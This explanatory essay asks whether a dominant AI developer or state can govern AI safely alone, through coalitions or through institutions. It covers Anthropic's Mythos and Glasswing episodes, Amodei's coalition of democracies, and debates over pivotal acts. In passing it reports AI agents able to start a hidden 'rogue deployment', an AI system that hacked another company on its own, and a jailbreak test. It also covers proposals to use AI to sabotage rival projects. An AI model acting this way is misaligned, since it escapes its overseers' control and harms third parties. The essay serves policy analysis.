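# Can a Dominant AI Developer or State Govern Safely Alone or Through Ad Hoc Coalitions?

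## What it means to govern AI from a position of dominance

AI governance covers the laws, agreements and company decisions that determine who may build and use powerful AI systems, and on what conditions. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Private companies build most of these models, and the leading companies are American. A dominant actor is a company or state far enough ahead to impose terms that others cannot easily refuse. It can use that position alone or with partners it picks, or it can first bind itself to lasting international institutions and accept limits on how it uses its advantage. Researchers, officials and AI companies disagree about which course is safe.

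The American developer Anthropic faced a small version of this decision in the spring of 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's maintainers. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That interval is its lead, the time a follower needs to match what the leading actor can do today. Anthropic chose to give defenders a head start rather than sell the model to everyone, keep it in house or leave the matter to a government. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations got access, and the company set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

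When Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, the White House objected on grounds of security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In early June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, Anthropic admitted about 150 new organisations from more than 15 countries. Ten days later Washington imposed an export control, a legal ban or licence requirement on transferring goods, software or access to foreigners. It covered two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specifics about the danger and that the company had to switch both models off for every customer. The controls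 ended on June 30. By then Anthropic had said it would give future frontier models to federal authorities for testing before release, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In under three months the company had acted on its own judgement, with a group it picked, and under government orders, all without a treaty.

### Unilateral action, coalitions and institutions

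A unilateral action is a decision that affects others but is made without their consent or any shared procedure. The June order is a clear example because foreign customers lost a service overnight and had no say in the decision.

An ad hoc coalition is a group of partners that forms quickly for one task, with no permanent body and easy exit. The concept comes from research on military and diplomatic cooperation. In a 2023 article in *International Affairs*, Yf Reykers, John Karlsrud, Malte Brosig and colleagues distinguished these coalitions from other forms of cooperation because they form at short notice, for a specific task and for a limited time. A durable institution is a standing arrangement that binds even its strongest member through its rules, its procedures and what that member would lose by leaving.

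Real arrangements rarely match these definitions exactly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. The proposed coalition has no end date and covers far more than one task, but each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. It helps to ask who consents to an arrangement, what a member would lose by leaving, and whether its rules bind the strongest member.

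| Arrangement | Who consents | Cost of leaving | Hold on the strongest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government alone | Anthropic would have had to break the law | None from abroad |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic and the organisations it admits | Loss of early access | Slight: Anthropic sets the entry requirements |
| Task force against Boko Haram | Five African states, then the African Union | Low | Slight |
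| Amodei's coalition of democracies | Member states | High for members that need others' chips | Unclear: members accept standards but keep full authority |
| World Trade Organization | All members | Loss of trading rights | Real on paper, weaker in practice |

The last row shows that a charter doesn't prove a powerful member is constrained. The World Trade Organization can rule against the United States, but the US government blocked appointments to its appeals body until that body stopped functioning in December 2019. In the coalition of democracies, a small member that depends on imported chips would lose much more by leaving than a member that controls the chip supply, so the prospect of that loss would do less to constrain the more powerful member.

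Coalitions can also weaken the institutions around them. Brosig and Karlsrud (2024), in *How Ad Hoc Coalitions Deinstitutionalize International Institutions*, studied the task force that Nigeria and its neighbours set up in 2014 to fight the armed group Boko Haram. They found that such coalitions can bypass an institution's decision-making procedures, wear down its established ways of working and draw away its resources. They explain in The Global Observatory's *The Multilateral System* (2024) that the European Union at first paid for the task force through the African Union, which led to complaints about delays. After a change of funding mechanism in 2021, the EU sent the money through a Swiss non-governmental organisation. The African Union still lent the operation legitimacy but lost most of its role in running it. Accountability also weakened, because direct funding carries far fewer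 of the strict rules on human rights and financial reporting that apply to funds passing through the United Nations.

This is one detailed case, and cause and effect are hard to separate in it. Brosig and Karlsrud themselves list an institution's inability to solve problems among the reasons states bypass it. AI has no strong world body for a coalition to weaken. The more likely harm is that a coalition that handles each emergency tolerably well would remove the pressure to build such a body.

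### Safe from what

"Safely" can mean three things here. The first is avoiding loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

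War is a separate danger. A state that fears falling permanently behind may launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from growing stronger. It may attack even when both sides would prefer a bargain, if nothing can hold the rising state to its promises once it is stronger. Theorists call this a commitment problem.

The leader itself could also abuse its power. Amodei gives the examples of an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse, and AI that infers the private details of every citizen's life from data already on sale. He includes companies in this concern, citing the East India Company as a firm that came to act like a state.

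A policy can reduce one of these dangers and increase another. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four strategies on each danger separately. In their "Light-Touch" world, where governments mostly leave companies alone, they rate the risk of losing control as high and the risk of war as middling. In their "Threat of Sabotage" world, states slow one another's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them. Slower development lowers the risk of losing control to middling, but the threats raise the risk of war to high. They rate a single American national project as high risk for loss of control, war and lasting tyranny. An international halt to frontier development gets their best ratings, but the ratings are judgements, and both researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. Readers who dispute the ratings can still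 assess each danger separately.

Their discussion of sabotage also gives a small example of the conflict. Tight security around an AI project keeps dangerous models away from terrorists, but it also stops rival states from seeing how far the project has got, so they may assume the worst. Verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement, has to give rivals some view of the project while keeping the models secure.

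Misuse by outsiders, such as criminals who use a model for hacking, is another danger, which Barnett and Scher put in a separate column. In disputes over dominance, it comes up mostly as the leader's reason for restricting access. But restricting access can also hinder defenders. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, the security adviser Camille Stewart Gloster pointed out that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the June suspension would cut this work short.

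### Why a few months might matter so much

In most industries, a six-month lead is worth a good year of sales. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out a two-part argument, called the dominance doctrine, that such a lead could be worth far more in AI.

The path to dominance begins when AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI. The number and skill of human researchers then no longer limit progress. Chips and energy may still limit it, but AI might ease those limits too by designing better hardware. Each improved model speeds up the development of the next, and a small lead grows until nobody else can catch up.

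The gap in capability between two developers is roughly the leader's lead in time multiplied by the pace of progress. If they are on the same path six months apart, the follower lacks half a year's progress at today's pace. Suppose AI then makes research ten times faster, for the leader at once and for the follower when it reaches the same point six months later. The follower is still six months behind, but that gap now amounts to five years of progress at today's pace. The lead in time grows only if something else separates the two, for instance if the leader has more chips or can deny them to the follower.

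AI already does part of this work. According to Amodei, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. But writing code is only one part of research, and outsiders can hardly tell from a developer's own reports how much faster research as a whole has become. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a survey of model use that revealed little about the overall risk.

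The other part of the argument is that a large gap can give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such an advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to make domination possible through cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, or enormous numbers of drones.

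*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's AI but fail to overwhelm one whose AI is slightly behind. The dominance doctrine depends on overwhelming the second kind of country, because a real rival will usually be close. It also depends on the leader keeping control of the AI it builds. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the difference between the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine. Both expect AI of overwhelming power, but in the extinction doctrine its makers lose control of it, so the winner of the race has no advantage to use.

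### States and developers

A dominant state has law, armed force and control over what crosses its borders, while a dominant developer has the model, the people who understand it and, increasingly, the money. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing in May 2025, compared with China's 15 percent, but the federal government does not own the models that run on it.

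The state and the developer therefore need each other, and events in 2026 showed both dependencies. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Segal notes that the American military was using Claude in its operations in Iran at the time. By April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the White House was discussing how to deploy Mythos inside the federal government while the effort to blacklist Anthropic continued.

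In June the dependence ran the other way, when one letter from the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market worldwide. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Yao Xu and Guo Borui, in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), conclude that aligning with national strategy does not spare a company from the state's orders and may leave it to absorb the commercial cost. They are equally sceptical of Anthropic's motives, and argue that the mandatory testing Amodei proposes would be least burdensome for a firm that already does it. Anthropic objected to the procedure. It accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

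The state's control also had a technical basis. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers reach it through services the company controls. A state cannot recall an open-weight model by order, because anyone can download its parameters and run them.

In China, by Segal's account, the Communist Party is clearly in command and steers private effort towards its own goals. The question of whether a developer could govern AI on its own authority therefore applies mostly to the United States for now. Amodei, who runs an American AI developer, worries that it isn't safe to entrust the technology fully to either companies or governments.

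### The main positions

Amodei wants democracies to hold the lead in AI together and draw in other countries by making membership in their coalition attractive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) prefers an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to a project that the United States runs alone. Supporters of a national project want the United States to race ahead and establish control over AI development everywhere. Others would let the leading developer decide what to release and to whom, arguing that it knows the model best and can act soonest.

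On the other side, some want binding international institutions before anyone uses a lead to set terms. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) takes this position in response to Amodei. Barnett and Scher go further and want governments to build, and eventually use, the means to halt frontier development worldwide. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose *Superintelligence Strategy* inspired the sabotage scenario, expect states to restrain one another by threatening to disable rivals' AI projects. A broad group, whose view Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much human work without giving any state or company the power to prevail over all the rest.

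## The case for a coalition of democracies that holds the lead

People who want a coalition of democracies to lead in AI worry most about falling behind. They expect AI to determine which states can defend themselves, and they doubt that any treaty will stop its development. They conclude that democracies should develop it first, then use the time before others catch up to make it safe and settle the terms of its use. Two essays from 2024 set out the argument in its current form, and in June 2026 Amodei turned it into a programme for governments.

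### From the Gulf War to the entente

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, so an attacker would normally have needed three to five times as many troops. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers at best, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000. He credits guided munitions, better sensors, early stealth aircraft and other products of a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

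Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest people, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of two or three years would then give its holder an advantage like the coalition's over Iraq in the Gulf War. Like others who believe AI could confer a decisive strategic advantage, he thinks such a lead would overcome nuclear deterrence, partly because the leader could locate the quietest submarines and sabotage launchers with tiny drones. He also thinks China could win the race. It had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he considered American laboratories so poorly guarded that China could steal their methods.

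Amodei set out the political half of the strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it the "entente strategy", a name he took from a then-forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use military superiority to exert pressure, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Adversaries would become increasingly isolated until they were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which the democracies' position at the end of the Cold War would become permanent.

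Later versions of the argument put more weight on caution. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described the lead as a buffer. It argued that denying autocracies chips for a few years would give democracies time they could "spend" on building AI more carefully while still finishing comfortably ahead. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the buffer at 12 to 24 months, which would mean that China could not match an American breakthrough of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

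### The coalition proposed in June 2026

The fifth section of *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and keep both from adversaries. They would have to act jointly because no country makes everything an advanced chip needs. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML builds essential machines in the Netherlands. Amodei wants Washington to tighten its existing controls on China and calls two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good start. He also asks allied democracies to consider similar laws. Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with chip supply chains, already exists.

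Members would also coordinate their safety rules. Amodei wants governments to require independent tests of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If countries' tests are compatible, companies can comply at lower cost and regulators can learn from each other. Police and intelligence services would work together to find terrorists trying to build weapons with AI.

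The members would defend one another as well. They would share intelligence gathered with AI and make sure that together they produce enough cyber defences, drones and secure computing for classified work. Membership would also bring civilian benefits. For example, if members harmonised their medical approvals, drugs developed with AI could reach patients in all of their countries sooner.

In return, each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. Amodei's suggestions include banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own people and closing the loophole that lets American agencies buy, in bulk, personal data they might otherwise need a warrant to collect.

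The coalition would start with democracies that already agree on most of its standards. It would then admit less naturally aligned countries that are willing to meet those standards to get the benefits. Each new member would increase both the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join. Even if it doesn't, he thinks the coalition would leave democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete repressive governments.

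In the 2024 essay, a country earned its share by supporting the coalition's strategy. The June version adds the condition that a member limit what its own government does with AI. It also drops the earlier call to scale up quickly.

The case for all this depends on six claims:

1. Powerful AI will be decisive in war and economic competition.
2. Somebody will build it and lead, whatever others decide.
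3. Democracies would be safer leaders than autocracies.
4. A lead buys time for safety work and bargaining power over rivals.
5. The world cannot build universal institutions before powerful AI arrives.
6. A coalition can widen until it does the work of a universal institution.

### Is the prize decisive, and must someone take it?

The Gulf War is a doubtful guide to a contest with China. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and bought its main arms abroad, while China has a nuclear arsenal and the world's largest manufacturing sector. The coalition's lead in 1991 also consisted of equipment already in the field. A state two years ahead in AI has better designs, but it must still turn them into aircraft, interceptors and drones. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten that step, though he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress.

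Amodei is more guarded. He writes that he isn't sure nuclear deterrence would hold against very powerful AI, and that the stakes are too high to rely on it. This makes his argument a form of insurance, which a person can accept while thinking a decisive advantage unlikely. But if a small chance of permanent defeat justifies an American effort to stay ahead, it also justifies a Chinese effort to avoid falling behind, perhaps by force. Amodei's comparison to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen also assumes a three-year lead, which is longer than the one to two years Anthropic is aiming for.

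Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast. He adds that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because nobody can force them to stop. This argument is in tension with the hope of a long lead, because nobody can stay two years ahead with a technology that others can build nearly as fast.

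Chips connect the two ideas. Amodei says China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, at 4 percent of Nvidia's total processing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The argument therefore depends on the chip supply being concentrated enough for a few governments to control. If it is, those governments also have some of the means to enforce a slowdown on China and on their own companies. Control over chips weakens the claim that a halt is impossible to enforce, though a halt would still not be easy.

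### Would democracies lead more safely?

The argument for democracies is strongest when the concern is abuse of power. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both fear that a dictatorship would become impossible to overthrow once AI replaced the soldiers, police and informers who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, but he trusts free societies because they can notice and correct their mistakes.

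Anthropic also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the center used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

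That gap is large, even considering that a competitor cites it and the competitor's government measured it. But it concerns misuse, so it is little evidence of whether a developer can control a system much more capable than itself. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that, in July 2026, OpenAI said its AI system had hacked into another AI company on its own. An elected government and a free press did not prevent the hack, but they may have made the public more likely to hear about it, which is the kind of correction Aschenbrenner has in mind.

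Critics on the left dispute the idea that democracies are safer for everyone else. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in Current Affairs, argues that authoritarianism describes how a state treats its own people and doesn't show that the state threatens others. It also objects to arming the United States, which it says had just invaded one sovereign country and was trying to starve another. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't remove the fear that any state with far better AI, including the United States, would be tempted to dominate its neighbours whatever its past behaviour.

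Amodei accepts part of this. His January list of actors who might use AI to seize power puts democracies that compete in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party. He compares them to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn on it. He would outlaw mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he wants enough people involved in running a drone army that a handful of officials can't use it alone. Each democracy would have to impose these limits on itself. The coalition could turn away an applicant that spies on its own citizens, but it would have little power to make the United States comply.

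### What the lead would buy

For anyone worried about loss of control, the most important benefit of a lead is time. Aschenbrenner imagines that the leader might have to stop for six months at the critical point, when AI is rapidly improving AI, to make sure it can trust its systems. With a two-year lead it could "cash in" those months and still be 18 months ahead, but he expects that a leader only two months ahead would have no margin and would race on out of fear.

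The same calculation shows that the plan needs a long lead. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", so a six-month pause could have used up most or all of it. A 12-month lead, the lower end of Anthropic's target, would leave six months after the pause. Any time the coalition uses for safety also reduces its military margin and its leverage over Beijing. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace and for coordination that includes authoritarian governments, but only as far as the American lead allows.

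The physicist Max Tegmark, whose group at MIT works on AI safety, thinks the strategy fails earlier. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a suicide race because both sides lose everything if either builds a system nobody can control. He believes researchers are much closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. If the democracies hurry, China will almost certainly hurry too, and both will cut corners on safety.

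Tegmark proposes that each country set binding safety standards in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Developers could sell any AI that people can control, but could not sell other AI until they gave quantitative guarantees of its safety. The United States and China could later align their rules and press other countries to follow. He therefore rejects the choice between American and Chinese dominance. In his view, even someone who fears permanent dictatorship more than extinction gains nothing from building a machine that neither government can control.

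Supporters of the coalition answer that a lead gives a government time to be cautious. A government that believes its rival is two months behind will not stop to run more tests, even if its safety standards are good. This is a fair reply to part of Tegmark's argument, but how much it answers depends on how the coalition gets its lead. A coalition can get further ahead by going faster or by slowing its rival down. Going faster, as Amodei proposed in 2024, brings dangerous systems closer for everybody, so Tegmark's objection applies in full. Denying China chips adds to the lead without speeding up development in the West, although it may push China to try harder. The lead must also be long enough to complete the research needed to make such systems safe. If that research takes ten years, a two-year lead only changes which side loses control first.

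The coalition also faces competition among its own companies. An American developer's closest competitors are usually other American developers, so a company can be two years ahead of China but only two weeks ahead of a domestic rival. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. Amodei's solution is to put all companies in the democracies under a common legal framework, but he wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even simple proposals of that kind. Without such a law, none of the country's companies may feel able to slow down, even if its lead over China gives them time to do so.

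A lead is also supposed to provide bargaining power. Once it is clear that the United States will win, Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal. In return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, China would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference in its affairs. He wants to offer terms partly because a losing state might otherwise make a last attempt to sabotage the winner. But China would have to trust a country that, by his account, could by then destroy China's forces without heavy losses. An earlier promise would be easier to believe, but China would have less reason to accept the deal because it could still hope to catch up.

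### Is there time for anything broader?

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international AI safety treaty "fanciful". He considers the nuclear agreements of the 1980s stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a few hundred secret ones would not have changed much. In AI, by contrast, he argues that a lead of months could be decisive, so a government could win by secretly breaking the agreement, and each side would fear that the other was about to try.

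Verification is the other obstacle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to check that the others had stopped. Amodei says he is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. He thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because dictators don't want terrorists to start epidemics either.

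These are good reasons to doubt that a worldwide agreement will arrive soon, but weaker reasons to prefer the coalition, which also needs laws. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and in June the two chip bills he relies on were still pending. The coalition's main advantage is that it can do some good while it is incomplete. If three governments agree to restrict chipmaking machines, China has fewer of them, but a halt that binds only three governments leaves a fourth free to pull ahead.

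The nuclear precedent also supports the coalition less than Aschenbrenner suggests. He credits the United States with using its lead to build the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, by offering help with civilian technology and backing the rules with its military power. But the United States built that system after it had lost its nuclear monopoly, and with its main rival's help. President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in 1953, four years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Washington negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty with Moscow, and five states had the bomb by the time it opened for signature in 1968.

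### Could the coalition become universal?

Amodei's offer would appeal to many countries. A middle-sized state without its own chip industry would gain computing power, medicines and protection, and would give up forms of surveillance that it may not want anyway. But the appeal depends on the lack of a good substitute. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese companies sell cheap, slightly weaker models, and data centres to run them, across much of the developing world. A government that can buy those has less reason to accept the coalition's conditions. The coalition could relax its standards to attract such countries, but those standards are the main thing that separates it from an ordinary alliance.

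China is the hard case, and the strategy's supporters have not agreed on what to offer it. Aschenbrenner would promise to leave China's government alone. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that democracies could provide AI services that autocracies would be unable to block. These would include a pocket AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, for everyone. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the essay as a plan to use AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and then to turn the same technology against them. A ruling party that interpreted the plan this way would be foolish to join. In January 2026 Amodei still wanted democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. The June proposal's respect for members' sovereignty is closer to Aschenbrenner's offer, but its conditions would still require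 China to dismantle much of its surveillance.

Beijing's public reaction has been hostile. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September proposals a "Cold War manual" for containing China and preserving American dominance. State newspapers exaggerate, but The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made the same comparison about the June essay. For the foreseeable future, the coalition would have to deal with China as a non-member. Ryan and others who want binding institutions first would include China from the start, since it is the rival whose restraint matters most.

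### Washington's version

The US government also wants to stay ahead of China, but it talks less about shared values. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. One of the plan's aims is to promote "the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning the chips, models and software that other countries would otherwise buy elsewhere. Anthropic supports such exports to allies and neutral countries, but Amodei objects to using the same reasoning to justify selling advanced chips to China. He likens such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

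The disagreement comes from different ideas of what the lead is for. If AI is mainly an industry, then every country that depends on American hardware adds to American influence, and even China might be a good customer. Amodei thinks AI resembles nuclear weapons more than telecommunications, so he cares about who has the hardware and what they do with it. His coalition would also impose rules on its members' own governments, which an export drive doesn't require.

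When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, President Trump answered that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) adds that he accepted the need for some regulation without giving details, and suggested that winning would help with the risks. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he later called the warnings a hoax and said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

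This is a serious problem for the claim that a lead gives its holder room to be cautious. The president of the leading country regards the lead as a reason to keep going. A later administration might choose differently, and Congress could act without waiting for one, but nothing in the coalition's design obliges its strongest member to give up any of its lead for safety. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the responsibility on the companies. He wrote that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and stop pretending that they needed anyone else's permission.

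## The case for and against action by the leading developer alone

Sacks's advice assumes that a developer can make AI safer without a law or partners. Two very different policies rest on that assumption. A developer can hold back a dangerous model or slow its own research, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, or it can use a safe and very powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Nobody has tried the second policy, but the argument for it came first and explains why some researchers thought one careful developer could determine the outcome.

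### One project that stops the others

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Barnett and Scher work, set out the argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Yudkowsky doubts that restraint by the leading project could protect anyone for long, because chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expected five other projects to be able to build an AI that could destroy the world two years after the first project could, and all five would have to be careful too.

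He concluded that the leader must use its lead for a "pivotal act", a step big enough to prevent anyone else from building such an AI. His example is using an AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the processors that run AI models. He offers this as a rough measure of how powerful the AI would have to be, and says it isn't what he would do.

A pivotal act requires a decisive strategic advantage and an AI that its makers can trust to use that advantage. Yudkowsky thought nobody was close to building such an AI, and by 2023 he was calling for a worldwide halt to frontier training instead. But his point about followers holds even if no pivotal act is possible. If several developers catch up and one of them is careless, a leader that makes only its own models safe has only delayed the danger.

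Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks it is a mistake even to plan for such an act. His 2022 essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that intending to shut down all other AGI projects by force, even nonviolent force such as hacking into a competitor's computers and wiping its data, does harm years before anyone can carry it out. A team with this intention has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other organisations then have good reason not to work with it, and its own staff find it harder to trust one another as it grows. If it does build AGI, it will make its most important decisions in a hurry.

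Foreign governments would have even more reason to worry than other companies. A government that believed an American developer planned to destroy its data centres would have a motive to attack first, whether or not the developer's AI ever worked. A plan meant to avoid loss of control would therefore make war more likely as soon as a rival discovered it.

Critch accepts that the world may need to change course, and in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he proposes doing so through many acts by many people and institutions. He concedes that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and require less extreme risks. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. According to one commenter on Critch's essay, he replied that Critch's main example, an "AI immune system", would itself need steps that are not currently politically acceptable. If so, perhaps nobody can name a plan that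 is both sufficient and politically ordinary. Defenders of pivotal acts add that "single heroic acts rarely change history" is only a rule of thumb, which doesn't establish whether AI is an exception.

Part of this dispute is out of date. In 2022 a coordinated slowdown was itself far outside ordinary politics. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly endorsed one, although the American president had not. A slowdown may still come too late, but it is now harder to argue that a drastic act by one project is the only option left.

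### The unilateralist's curse

Even a developer with good motives might be wrong about whether an action would help. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine several people who can each take the same action alone. Each estimates whether it would do more good than harm, and every estimate contains some error. Since one person is enough to bring the action about, the result depends on whoever is most optimistic. In one of their examples, scientists who have accidentally created a dangerous virus disagree about whether to publish the details, which become public if even one of them publishes.

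Suppose an act would be harmful, and each actor capable of it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it good. If their errors are independent, the chance that five actors all hold back is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance that at least one acts. With ten actors, that chance rises to 40 percent. In general, if *n* actors each have a probability *p* of misjudging the act, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

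| Actors able to act | Each wrong 2% of the time | Each wrong 5% of the time | Each wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |

People usually cite the curse as a reason against unilateral action, but it also gives some support to a dominant actor. If only one developer can release a certain kind of dangerous model, there is only one chance to misjudge the release, so the risk of this kind of mistake is lower than with ten near-equal developers. In the example, it falls back to 5 percent, as the top row of the table shows.

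The advantage is smaller than it looks, because dominance doesn't reduce the number of decisions to be made. A leader that faces five separate decisions, with a 5 percent chance of error each time, also has a 23 percent chance of getting at least one wrong. It may misjudge more often than a developer with competitors would, because it has no equals to check its reasoning and may have a lot of money at stake. And because developers hire from one another and read the same research, their errors are correlated, so adding or removing one changes the risk by less than the table suggests.

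The advantage is also temporary, because each developer that catches up could make its own mistake. The leader can withhold a dangerous model for as long as it likes, but once others can build one too, the public's safety depends on whichever developer is least careful.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by pooling their evidence or acting only if a majority agrees. They also point out that the curse works in reverse when every member can block a beneficial action, because the most pessimistic member then decides and the group does too little. A slowdown that needs every developer's consent has this weakness. If each of ten developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one does.

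### Project Glasswing

Withholding a model is the mildest step a leading developer can take alone, and usually the easiest to undo, since it can release the model later. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in early April 2026, is the clearest example so far.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and write working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic reported that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* mentions 271 in Firefox and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use. Anthropic feared that other developers would soon release similar models without safeguards.

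The partners that got the first chance to fix flaws also included Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports widely used free software. They ran the model on their own code and on programs that many others depend on, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

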